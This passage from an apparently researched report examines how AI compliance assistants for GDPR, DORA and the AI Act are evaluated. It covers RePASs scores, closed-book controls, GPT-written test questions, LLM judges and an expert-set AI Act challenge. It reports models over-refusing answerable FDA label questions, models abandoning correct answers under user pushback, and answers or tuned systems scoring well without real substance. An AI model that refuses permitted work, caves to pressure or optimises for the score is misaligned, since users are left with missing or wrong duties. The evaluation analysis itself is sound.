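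Some of the uncovered obligations were probably irrelevant to the question, so the model may have been right to omit them. Still, a bank worried about missing obligations might reasonably prefer the system that searched with embeddings alone. It covered 0.232 of the obligations, more than the top-scoring system, but its composite score was only 0.485 because its support was lower and its contradiction higher.

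### Answers from models that never had the rules

A copied answer can score well without answering the question. A closed-book control tests whether an answer can also score well when the model isn't given the rules. Researchers ask the model the same question without the passages and compare its score with the one it gets when it has them.

Deußer and colleagues ran this control with Qwen2.5-7B and Teuken. They calculated RePASs against the retrieved passages, even though the models had not received them.

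| Model | Passages supplied? | Questions | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 132 | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 150 | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | No | 89 | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 150 | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Both models' scores fell by only 0.011 when they answered without passages. Deußer and colleagues read these closed-book answers and found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

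Without the passages, Qwen's coverage fell by 0.132, as expected, and its support fell by 0.011, for a total loss of 0.143. But contradiction also fell, by 0.108, which offset about three-quarters of that loss. Dividing the remaining 0.035 by 3 gives a drop in the score of about 0.012, or 0.011 when calculated from the rounded scores.

Contradiction fell because vague statements are hard to contradict. If the assistant tells the bank to "notify the relevant authorities promptly", no provision of the GDPR or DORA conflicts with that. If it gives a deadline of 72 hours, the entailment model may find a conflict with another deadline in the passages, even when 72 hours is right.

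Support stayed high because the best match can come from anywhere in the retrieved text, and a rulebook is likely to contain some sentence that implies a general statement about keeping records or informing the regulator.

Deußer and colleagues conclude that only coverage clearly separates answers written with and without the rules. That fits Qwen's results, but Teuken's support score fell by 0.108 without the rules, more than its coverage score, which fell by 0.085. The composite score hid the drop in support because Teuken's contradiction score improved by 0.160, cancelling most of both losses.

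The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the averages cover different numbers of questions. Qwen's closed-book average omits 18 of the 150 questions. If those 18 answers had each scored 0.333, its average would have been 0.618 and the gap 0.050, which is still small. Teuken's average omits 61 questions, and the same assumption would widen its gap to 0.145, so Qwen's result is stronger evidence.

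Both models are also small. A leading model might use the passages better and might have retained much more of the rules from training, so its closed-book answers could be better in substance as well as in score. Evaluators would have to repeat the control for each model, but the weakness in the formula doesn't depend on a model's size.

Adding three sample answers to Qwen's prompt raised its score from 0.668 to 0.725, about five times the gain from giving it access to the rules. Extra training produced the same score of 0.725. Deußer and colleagues therefore describe their training gains as gains in RePASs, not as proof that the answers are better supported by the rules.

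### Do other faithfulness scores have the same faults?

Many developers use general-purpose scores instead. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit from 2023, has a language model break an answer into short claims and check each one against the retrieved passages. Its faithfulness score is the share of claims that the passages support. Other checkers also split answers into claims and check each one, often with a smaller model trained for the task, and some report a verdict on each claim. SummaC, which was built to check summaries, is closer to the support term in RePASs. Its simplest form finds the best match for each sentence and averages the results.

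Splitting an answer into claims has three advantages. A checker can accept the correct half of a sentence and reject the other. It can also compare a claim with all the passages together, so it is less likely to penalise an answer that combines two provisions. Finally, an answer with no supported claims scores zero instead of 0.333.

But these scores still depend on the retrieved passages. The table, which does not report test results, compares what the two definitions imply for the bank's question, assuming that the checking models make no mistakes.

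| Answer | RePASs | Share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the retrieved passages | Close to 1 | 1 |
| States one duty correctly and omits the other retrieved duties | Loses marks for coverage | 1 |
| States one duty correctly when the search missed the others | High | 1 |
| Gives 96 hours, based on the retrieved Omnibus proposal | High | 1 |
| Makes ten claims, one of them false | Loses at most about 0.07 | 0.9 |
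| Makes only vague remarks that the passages happen to support | High support, little or no coverage | 1 |

The main advantage of RePASs, shown in the second row, is that it tests for complete coverage. Malviya and colleagues note that general scores such as RAGAS and SummaC mainly check whether an answer agrees with its source and don't test whether it is complete.

RAGAS also offers a relevance score. A language model writes questions that the answer would fit, and the software measures how closely they resemble the original question. This should catch an assistant that copies rules on an unrelated subject. It would do little to catch a relevant but incomplete answer, since a paragraph on the 72-hour deadline fits a question about whom to notify of a data breach.

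Checking claims one at a time would probably make it harder for closed-book answers to score well, because the checker should reject an invented form or deadline as unsupported. But the vague sentence about notifying the relevant authorities would still pass. Deußer and colleagues' control doesn't cover claim-by-claim scores, so a developer who relies on one should run the same control on it.

Verdicts on individual claims are more useful than the average. If an answer makes ten claims and scores 0.9, an officer can't tell from the score which claim is unsupported. A list of the verdicts identifies that claim, so an officer who reads it can spot one false deadline among nine true, harmless claims.

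### Why developers still use scores without model answers

The obvious alternative is to compare each answer with an expert's, but expert answers are scarce. Gokhan and colleagues struggled to find enough experts even to validate their questions, and the experts who took part checked only a small subset. Preparing the 40 documents took more than 300 hours of work before anyone wrote an answer. Aushev and colleagues wanted to check their results with other measures but had no reference answers.

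Compliance questions are also often confidential, so firms can't easily pool their answers. Reference answers go out of date, too. If the Digital Omnibus changed the notification deadline, an expert would have to revise every reference answer that mentions 72 hours. A score based on retrieved passages doesn't need these revisions, as long as the search returns the right version of the law.

A faithfulness score can also be calculated for answers to questions that no expert has answered, which include nearly everything staff ask once an assistant is in use. If it flags a sentence that none of the passages support, the officer can check that sentence before acting on it. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. The score is much less useful for confirming that an answer is correct, because an answer can score high even if it leaves out a report or uses the wrong version of a rule.

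A developer comparing systems can interpret the scores more easily by also scoring a few deliberately bad answers: the copied passages, a closed-book answer, and an answer to a different question. In Deußer and colleagues' test, Qwen's score of 0.668 might have looked decent without the closed-book score of 0.657 for comparison. The developer can also delete a relevant passage and see whether the score falls. With RePASs it may well rise, because the answer then has fewer obligations to cover.

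## How far can the test questions and the AI judges be trusted?

A test score also depends on who wrote the questions and who marked the answers. Because experts are scarce, developers often use language models for both jobs.

### How GPT-4 wrote ObliQA

Gokhan and colleagues started from the 40 Abu Dhabi rulebooks, about 640,000 words, and used only passages that contain obligations. For some questions, they gave GPT-4 a single passage and asked for a realistic question that the passage implicitly answers. For the rest, they sorted the rules into 69 topics and drew random groups of rules from within a topic. They then told GPT-4 to imagine preparing the questions a compliance officer would ask the regulator.

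The researchers filtered the results with an entailment model, which tested whether each passage implied the question. They dropped passages that contradicted the question and kept neutral ones that leaned towards implying it. This test is odd because a question makes no claim for a passage to imply, so the filter probably measured little more than whether the passage and the question were about the same subject.

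The filter also left only one passage for 75% of the 7,254 questions that GPT-4 wrote from two passages. If the filter wrongly dropped the other passage, a retriever gets no credit for finding it. Across the whole set, 76% of questions have a single passage.

Experts at Abu Dhabi Global Market then reviewed 991 questions, just under 4% of the set, and the 1,847 passages attached to them. They accepted every question as one they would expect. They judged 87% of the passages relevant, 9% relevant but not a direct answer, and nearly all the rest irrelevant. This is good evidence that most attached passages are relevant to their questions. But the experts rated only the attached passages, so their ratings don't show whether relevant rules were missing.

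Two examples printed in the paper are flawed. One question asks the regulator for case studies of conduct it has found compliant. The attached passages explain that the regulator has the burden of proof but contain no case studies, so the right response would be to abstain. ObliQA treats the question as answerable. The other question asks what the manager of a "Passported Fund" should monitor. One of its two passages concerns the internal procedures of "Reporting UAE Financial Institutions", so a retriever that sensibly returns only the other one scores 50% recall.

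### Questions that borrow the rule's wording

The fund question also shows why a question written from a passage is easy to match to it. It asks how to confirm that the fund is "managed and operated within its constitutional framework", and the rule requires the fund to be "managed and operated in compliance with its constitution". A keyword search would almost certainly match the two. If GPT-4 wrote a question from Article 19 of DORA, it would probably mention a "major ICT-related incident", whereas the bank's officer, who hasn't read the article, asks what to do about stolen customer data.

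On ObliQA's public test questions, BM25 had a recall@10 of 76.1%, and the best large embedding model reached only 79.5%. Taking the surrounding document into account barely helped. Gokhan and colleagues say this is because GPT-4 saw only the target passages when it wrote the questions, which made them fairly self-contained.

A language model can write more natural questions if it starts from a real one. Ju and Lee didn't tell reviewers which questions came from the official FAQ, and the reviewers rated the model's variations about as realistic as the FAQ questions. But Qwen's claims scored higher on the variations, so a question that looks realistic isn't necessarily as hard as a real one.

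### What the questions leave out

Every ObliQA question comes from a rule and is supposed to have an answer in the collection, so an assistant that never abstains loses nothing. Staff also ask questions of other kinds:

| Kind of question | Example from the bank | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable from the collection | Does our contract with the card processor require us to tell them? | States that the rules don't settle this and that someone must read the contract |
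| False premise | Which paragraph of Article 33 sets the fine for late notification? | Points out that Article 33 sets no fine |
| Missing fact | When is our initial notification to the supervisor due? | Asks when the bank classified the incident, or sets out the possibilities |
| Conflicting texts | Which EDPB guidelines apply to a breach at our office outside the EU, the old or the new? | Explains that the new set replaced the old one |

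*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of whether models decline to answer when they should, separates the first kind from the third. It classes a question as lacking context if more information would make it answerable, whereas some questions have no agreed answer however much detail the user adds. An assistant should respond differently to each. If it only declines to answer the question about the initial notification, the officer may not realise that supplying one missing time would settle it.

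*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) fills part of the gap with 60 questions on the GDPR and 60 on Saudi Arabia's data protection law, each in English and Arabic. For each law, 18 questions ask for an article that doesn't exist and nine suggest the wrong article. But the questions are mostly about which article governs a subject, which is much simpler than working out what a firm must do.

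### Training and test questions from the same rulebooks

ObliQA has separate questions for training, validation and testing, but Deußer and colleagues found that all three sets draw on some of the same rulebooks. A retriever can therefore be tested on a passage that it already learned to match to similar questions during training. This data leakage makes its score overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar rules.

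To prevent it, they assigned whole rulebooks to each part: 32 for training, six for validation and two for testing. They had to discard any question whose passages landed in different parts. The paper reports a loss of 989 question–passage pairs, but the set also shrank by exactly 989 questions, so each "pair" seems to be a question.

The discarded questions make up under 4% of ObliQA but about 15% of its multi-passage questions. Each one combined rules from different rulebooks, as the bank's question does. The new split is therefore a fairer test of a trained retriever, but it is less representative of compliance work.

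Deußer and colleagues don't measure how much leakage inflated earlier scores, and we can't work it out by comparing their results with older ones, because the scores also differ for other reasons. BM25 needs no training, so this kind of leakage can't help it, but its recall@10 is still lower on their validation questions (67.8%) than on the original test questions (76.1%). That difference must come from the questions or the software.

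### Why recall fell on the hidden questions

In the 2025 competition, AUEB's retriever combined BM25 with two embedding models, one for law and one for finance. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) reports a recall@10 of 81.1% on the public test questions. With a reranker added, recall@10 was 69.4% on the competition's 446 hidden questions.

Part of the gap could come from tuning, because the team chose the weight for each search method by trying a few combinations on the public test questions. But the finance model alone had already scored 79.0%, so this can account for only about two points. Leakage between training and test questions is an unlikely cause, because the team used ready-made models and didn't train them on ObliQA. Chance is also an unlikely cause, since a sample of 446 questions has a margin of error of roughly four points.

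The most likely explanation is that the hidden questions were harder. *Enhancing Regulatory Compliance Through Automated Retrieval, Reranking, and Answer Generation* (2025) reports a recall@10 of 79% on the public questions for what appears to be the entry of another team, Havelsan, which scored 67.7% on the hidden questions. BM25 alone scored 76.1% on the public questions, and an earlier version of the ObliQA paper reports 64.2% for it on what seem to be the hidden ones. All three retrievers lost between 11 and 12 points, including BM25, which had no weights to tune to the public questions.

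It isn't clear why the questions were harder. They might need more passages or share fewer words with the rules, but the overview by Gokhan and colleagues doesn't break them down. It also lists BM25 at 76.1%, which would put BM25 ahead of almost every team. This is identical to its public score, so the organisers probably carried it over. If BM25's true score on the hidden questions was about 64%, most teams beat it.

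A firm should expect a similar or larger drop when its own staff start asking questions, because their questions won't come from the dataset that supplied both the public and the hidden ones.

### Do newer test sets fix these faults?

Gokhan and Briscoe built ObliQA-MP to test questions that need several passages. They started with 13,191 candidate questions and had GPT-4.1 check every attached passage. It judged that 20% of the passages had no connection to the question and only 14% answered it directly, although all of them had passed the earlier entailment filter. They kept the 2,976 questions that had at least one direct answer and one other connected passage. BM25's recall@10 fell from 76.1% on the original set to 56.1% on ObliQA-MP.

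Some of that drop may come from bad labels. The question about the Passported Fund is still in the set, with the same irrelevant passage. GPT-4.1 labelled the passage "indirectly connected" while noting that it doesn't mention fund managers or Passported Funds. Gokhan and Briscoe leave an expert audit to future work. They trained their embedding models on the training questions, but they split the questions at random, so the same rulebooks almost certainly appear in both training and testing again. Because every question has a direct answer, the set still can't test abstention.

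Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with generic drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build *FDARxBench*, a set of 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels. It includes 3,400 questions that need two sections of a label and 3,935 that the label can't answer. Drug labels mostly state facts about a medicine, so the set is only a rough guide to how well AI answers questions about duties.

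A language model wrote these questions too, but the experts were more critical than ObliQA's. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 of them, and the published rates imply that they rejected 15. In the paper's example, a question about whether a drug causes cancer in mice is less useful than one about taking it with food. Xiong and colleagues used GPT to apply the same standard to the full set. On the sample of 50, GPT rejected only four of the 15 questions the experts rejected, so the full set probably contains many that an assessor would consider useless.

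The unanswerable questions are an improvement, but they test an easy version of the problem. The researchers put a biomedical term into a template and checked that the term appeared nowhere in the label, so a model can pass by detecting that the term is missing. The bank's unanswerable question is harder because the GDPR and DORA cover suppliers and notification at length but don't determine what a particular contract requires.

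Nine of the ten models correctly declined at least 96% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined many answerable ones. GPT-5.1 declined 20% of the answerable single-section questions and 31% of the two-section ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have shown these errors, and an assistant that always declines would have scored perfectly on it.

GPT-5.1 also answered 52% of the two-section questions correctly without the label, compared with 46% with the full label. Its refusals probably explain part of the difference. Even so, about half of these questions don't require the label, so they are a poor test of whether a system uses its sources.

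Several test sets cover the EU's AI Act. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) has four tasks: classifying a system's risk level, finding the relevant articles, listing obligations and answering questions. A RAG system reached F1 scores of 0.87 on prohibited uses and 0.85 on high-risk ones. But language models generated the benchmark's scenarios, and real product descriptions are likely to be vaguer.

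In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and legal experts marked whether each system violated particular articles. The expert labels make the marking more trustworthy, but the task is to assess a document rather than answer a question. Only *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) relied mainly on experts to write both its 110 questions and the marking criteria.

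### How an LLM judge marks an answer

A judge usually receives the question, the answer, marking instructions, and either a reference answer or a list of points the answer should contain. It can choose the better of two answers, grade an answer on a scale, or mark each point on the list as pass or fail.

A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Virgolin and colleagues, found three biases in LLM judges. Position bias means that the order of two answers affects which one the judge chooses. A tester can detect this by swapping the answers and asking again. Verbosity bias favours longer answers, which is a problem in compliance because a longer answer may contain more duties or just more words. Judges also tend to favour their own answers, so it is safer to use a judge from a different developer than the model being tested.

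A checklist limits these biases, but a judge that checks only the list will miss false claims in an answer. It will pass an answer to the bank's question that includes every point on the list but adds a false duty to notify the ECB.

A poor reference answer can also mislead a good judge. Xiong and colleagues warn that their reference answers come from narrow extracts of each label, so the judge may mark a correct answer wrong because it is more complete than the reference.

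### How often judges agree with people

Researchers have compared AI judges with people on several kinds of legal answers. *LEXam* (2025) used law exams, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used questions about statutes, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used human rights cases. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used pairs of legal arguments written by models. Xiong and colleagues checked their judge on a few answers about drug labels.

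Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for grades.

| Study | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
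|---|---|---|
| *LEXam*, 50 answers | Average correlation of 0.70 between three legal experts | Judges closer than each expert to the other two experts' average, on 34 to 37 answers |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Kappa 0.88 | 88.3% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 34 answers | 50% to 88%, depending on the pair of people and the type of question | 79% on single-section questions, 73% on two-section ones |
| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | 97% on whether a reasoning step is present | 96% to 98% on whether a step is present; correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 on how thorough it is |
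| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, 500 pairs | Alpha 0.615 | 84%, kappa 0.756 |

The highest agreement percentages are the least informative. In the human rights study, people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but their kappa was only 0.14. According to the paper, nearly all the steps were present, so there was little to disagree about. A judge that always answered "present" would also have scored very well. These figures therefore don't show that a judge would notice a missing step, and the experiment by Fox and colleagues on medical notes suggests that it often wouldn't.

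The AI judges' grades for thoroughness were only weakly related to people's grades, partly because most of the people's grades were within a point of each other. But compliance officers need to know how thorough an answer is, and this study gives them little reason to trust an AI judge's grade for it.

The *LEXam* result is the most favourable to LLM judges. The researchers left out each of three experts in turn and compared that expert's grade, and the combined grade of several LLM judges, with the average of the other two experts' grades. The judges' combined grade was closer to that average every time. Part of this advantage probably comes from combining several grades, which smooths out random variation. The result supports using a panel of LLM judges to compare systems on exam answers, but it doesn't show how the panel would treat a rare, serious error, such as a wrong deadline in an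 otherwise excellent answer.

In *Beyond Case Law*, the AI judge was stricter than people. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, often because they were underspecified, and accepted only 3% of those that people considered wrong. It would therefore have reported an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% when people judged the answers. This strictness may be useful in compliance, where an underspecified answer can omit the condition that matters.

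A firm that has measured how often a judge rejects correct answers and passes wrong ones can correct for these errors. Suppose the judge passes 85% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, and passes 80% of an assistant's answers overall. If *x* is the true share of correct answers, then 0.85*x* + 0.03(1 − *x*) = 0.80, so *x* is about 94%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers, so the firm needs its own experts to mark a sample from the same assistant.

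An AI judge that disagrees with people on 16% of comparisons can still identify a much better assistant, but it may rank two assistants in the wrong order if the real difference between them is a few points.

Few of these checks involved people who do compliance work. The raters in *Beyond Case Law* were two of its authors, who could see the official answers. Computer scientists and biomedical data scientists, not FDA assessors, checked Xiong and colleagues' judge. In the AI Act test, Virgolin and colleagues sampled 50 of the judge's decisions, and one reviewer agreed with all of them.

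Experts also disagree, which limits how well any judge can do. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two practising Greek lawyers graded answers to 87 bar exam questions on the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), having experts mark answers one small point at a time raised their agreement on correctness by 11% but didn't help them agree on relevance. Even experts who mark answers this way may therefore disagree about whether a duty belongs in the answer.

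The most useful check on an AI judge that grades a compliance assistant is whether it detects when an answer omits a duty. A firm can test this by taking answers its lawyers have approved, deleting one duty from each, and counting how many the judge still passes.

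## How well do current assistants answer when experts set the questions?

In 2026 Virgolin and colleagues wrote 110 questions about the EU's AI Act, invited developers to enter their assistants, and compared the entries with general-purpose models that any firm can use. The four best systems answered 89% to 90% of the questions fully correctly. Two of those four were general-purpose models, so a firm doesn't necessarily get better answers by buying a specialist product.

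### How the challenge worked

The AI Act places different duties on providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them. In one of the harder questions, a private contractor runs a region's gas supply for the local government. It licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor wants to know which parts of the Act to read and whether it must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. A full answer has to explain that the contractor may have become a provider, cover the duties of both providers and deployers, and state that this use doesn't require the assessment.

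One person wrote the questions and a second reviewed them. A language model suggested some questions, which the writer rewrote or discarded. Each question has up to five criteria that a good answer must meet and usually a list of provisions it should cite. GPT-5.4 marked each answer as pass or fail on each criterion, and software compared the answer's citations with the list.

The organiser, the German company regenold, contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five took part. They saw three sample questions but none of the test questions. Developers who expected to do badly had good reason to decline, so the typical product may be worse than these five. Entrants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and two did.

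The three baselines were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic RAG system with mostly default settings that retrieved five excerpts from the Act, and an undisclosed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

In easy mode, each system received only the question. In hard mode, the question came after nine scripted questions and answers about the Act. After the system answered, an automated user objected that the answer seemed incorrect and might contain hallucinations, then asked again, and only the final answer counted.

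| System | Fully correct, easy mode | Fully correct, hard mode | Exact references, easy mode | Exact references, hard mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with RAG (baseline) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 82.3% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
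| Model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 61.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 51.3% |

An answer is fully correct if it meets every criterion. The exact-reference score is the average share of expected provisions that the system cited, down to the paragraph.

### Who won, and on what

The test can't rank the four best systems on correctness. In easy mode, each answered 98 to 100 of the 110 questions fully correctly, depending on the system and the judging run. At a score near 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points. The weakest system answered 69 fully correctly, so the test does separate good assistants from poor ones.

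The official ranking uses an overall score, the geometric mean of eight measures. Two measure the correctness of answers and two the correctness of references. The others reward short answers, short lists of references, a professional tone and speed. Pharos Labs came first and Ansvar AI second, and they were the only entrants to beat all three baselines in both modes.

Nearly all of Pharos's easy-mode lead over GPT-5.5 with RAG comes from shorter answers and fewer references. The geometric mean of the four correctness measures alone is 93.4 for both systems, and 94.9 for Ansvar. GPT-5.5 with RAG cited nearly one unexpected provision for every expected one. These extra references take an officer some time to read, but they matter less than a missing duty, and Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that some may be relevant.

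The overall score also penalises thorough searching. A system loses one point of speed for every second it takes, and an answer that takes more than 100 seconds scores zero. Ontario Power Generation's search agent typically spends 10 to 20 minutes on a complex task, so it would get zero for speed and zero overall, even if every answer were perfect. A bank with four hours to notify its supervisor might be willing to wait 20 minutes for a complete list of its duties.

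Almost every answer passed for tone, so tone barely affected the ranking. The university lab's system answered fewer than two-thirds of the questions fully correctly, yet it scored 97% for tone in easy mode and 100% in hard mode, so an officer can't judge whether an answer is correct by how professional it sounds.

### Exact citations and hard questions

The four best systems found 90% to 96% of the expected references in easy mode, and the other four found 54% to 71%. Weaker systems often cited the right article without the right paragraph. Antifragile AI, for example, found 92% of the expected articles and annexes but only 71% of the exact references. The wrong paragraph can reverse the answer, as with the weekend extension for DORA reports.

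A good citation is weak evidence that the answer is complete. Across individual answers, the correlation between answer correctness and reference correctness was only 0.18.

The question author rated each question as easy, medium or hard. These failure rates are averages over all eight systems and both modes, so they are higher than the best systems' rates.

| Difficulty | Questions | Average number of criteria | Individual criteria failed | Answers that failed at least one criterion | Exact references missed |
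|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 | 1.8 | 13.0% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Medium | 58 | 2.8 | 8.4% | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| Hard | 18 | 3.7 | 12.6% | 30.8% | 24.0% |

Answers to hard questions failed almost twice as often as answers to easy ones, but the systems failed individual criteria at about the same rate on both. Hard questions have more criteria, so an answer has more chances to miss one. Once Virgolin and colleagues controlled for the number of criteria, the link between difficulty and failure was no longer significant.

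In about half of the ten questions with the most failures, the problem was an omission. For example, answers about the gas contractor left out the duties of deployers, and answers about using sensitive personal data to detect bias left out the need to comply with data protection law.

### Did pushback change the answers?

Hard mode, in which the user objects to the system's answer, lowered some scores and raised others. GPT-5.5 with web search lost about four points of full correctness, and Pharos and Ansvar lost about three each. Losses were expected because language models sometimes give up a correct answer when a user objects. The anonymous company's system gained almost five points, and the model with built-in search gained almost six. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that when the original answer was poor, the objection was a useful prompt to try again.

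The objection was also mild. The automated user asked the system to think about what might be incorrect, but didn't propose a wrong answer. An officer who insists that the GDPR deadline is 96 hours puts more pressure on an assistant, because agreeing would mean accepting a specific error. Hard mode added a long conversation along with the objection, so the results don't show which caused a change.

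### How much does a score of 90% prove?

If the bank's questions were like these, an officer who asked one of the best systems 20 questions would get about two answers that failed at least one criterion. The bank's questions are probably harder. The challenge covered a single law, and its questions with expected references needed only 1.3 references on average, while the stolen-data question needs at least five provisions from three legal acts.

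The AI Act is also a prominent law, and GPT-5.5 may have learned much of it in training. All three baselines could search, so without a closed-book control we can't tell how much the search contributed. Scores could be much lower on a firm's less familiar rulebook.

The challenge also didn't have human experts answer the questions, so the results don't show whether 90% is better or worse than a specialist would score. A specialist might have failed some criteria too, especially those that depend on how the author wanted the answer phrased.

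The reviewer who checked the AI judge agreed with all 50 sampled decisions, but in two of those cases the judge had given different verdicts when it marked the same answer three times. If the sample had included the other verdict in both cases, agreement would have been 96%.

This check is better at detecting criteria that the judge wrongly failed than ones it wrongly passed. Just over half of the sampled decisions were on criteria that the judge had failed or marked inconsistently. Of the other 24 decisions, 14 concerned tone, leaving ten ordinary decisions about correctness, which are too few to show how often the judge passes an answer that leaves something out.

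The judge also wasn't told to look for false claims that the criteria didn't cover. Longer answers tended to be less correct, with a correlation of 0.5 between brevity and full correctness, so Virgolin and colleagues suspect that long answers contain more false claims, though they didn't test this directly.

### When "not necessarily" is the better answer

The reviewer checked whether the judge had applied the criteria, but not whether the criteria were right. The judge was instructed never to question them. At least two of the criteria are questionable, because they fail systems for mentioning uncertainty that exists in the law.

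Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as employment and education. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. One question asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for such a use is high-risk. To meet the criterion, an answer must clearly say no, and "not necessarily" fails. Answers to this question failed in 45 of 48 judgments. Answers to a similar question about systems that detect patterns in decisions failed in 43 of 48.

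Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
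- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

But the exemption has an exception of its own. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

When asked whether software that removes duplicate job applications is high-risk under the EU AI Act, an assistant should usually answer no. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* lists detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the software also profiles the applicants, the correct answer is yes.

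Hedging is easier to justify for the question about patterns. Suppose a bank uses software to find credit decisions that depart from its usual practice. The software may be exempt if it flags those decisions for a person to review, but it doesn't meet that condition if it changes them without proper human review. The question doesn't distinguish between these kinds of system, so a flat no would be wrong for some of the systems it covers.

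The best answer would be something like "usually not, provided the system doesn't profile people", followed by the other conditions. "Not necessarily" without an explanation would be accurate but not much use to an officer. The scripted conversation in hard mode included the profiling exception, so systems that mentioned it were following a rule the test had given them.

Answering only "no" could also leave out other duties. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* notes that the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in these cases, but that lawmakers kept it with a simpler procedure.

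Later guidance also supports caution. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as allowing only a limited exception for parts of a larger system that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

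Virgolin and colleagues concede that these two criteria may partly reflect the author's preference. Accepting hedged answers would add at most two correct answers, or 1.8 points, to a system's score, and would hardly affect the ranking because nearly every system failed both. The greater danger is that developers will use the published test to improve their products. An assistant tuned to answer these questions with an unqualified no would learn to leave out exceptions.

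Some hedges don't deserve credit, though. Another question is whether a firm must keep logs if it uses a powerful language model to check whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. GPT-5.5 with RAG answered that this would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. This question states exactly what the system does, so the assistant could have checked whether it fell within one.

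### A law that changed during the test

The answer key states the law as of 1 May 2026. On 27 July, during testing, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. The change affects at least three of the questions that systems most often got wrong.

| Subject of the question | Law in the answer key | Law since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Article 10(5) sets the conditions for providers of high-risk systems. | Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and also covers deployers and other AI systems. |
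| High-risk systems already on the market | The cut-off date is 2 August 2026. | The cut-off is the date the main high-risk rules start to apply: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. |
| An AI module that controls an industrial robot's speed near workers | Article 43(3) on conformity assessment applies. | Most of the Act, including Article 43, no longer applies directly to machinery. |

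An assistant that answered the robot question from the amended law would lose marks for its references, even though its answer would be more useful to a manufacturer. Virgolin and colleagues tested entrants in the order they signed up, so some systems may have answered before the amendment and others after it.

The amendment probably didn't cause many of the recorded failures. In the published examples, Pharos cited Article 43(3) for the robot, as the answer key required, and lost marks for missing a different article. Its answer about sensitive data omitted data protection law, which applies under both versions. Using the law as of a fixed date is also a reasonable way to compare systems, provided everyone knows which version to apply. But a firm that reuses the test in December 2026 needs to update the answer key first, or assistants with outdated documents will have an advantage.

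White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI rules from the rest of the Digital Omnibus and passed them first. The changes to the GDPR, which would give the bank 96 hours to report the stolen data, are still under negotiation. An assistant that finds a page announcing that the "Digital Omnibus" has entered into force might wrongly conclude that the 96-hour deadline already applies.

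### Earlier tests of commercial legal tools

Before these assistants, the best-known products of this kind were legal research tools, whose sellers made strong promises. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such promises with 202 questions about US law. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad.

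They count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim, so the term covers more than invented cases. An answer is accurate if it is correct and its main claims have valid citations. It is incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives a correct answer without citing sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
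|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
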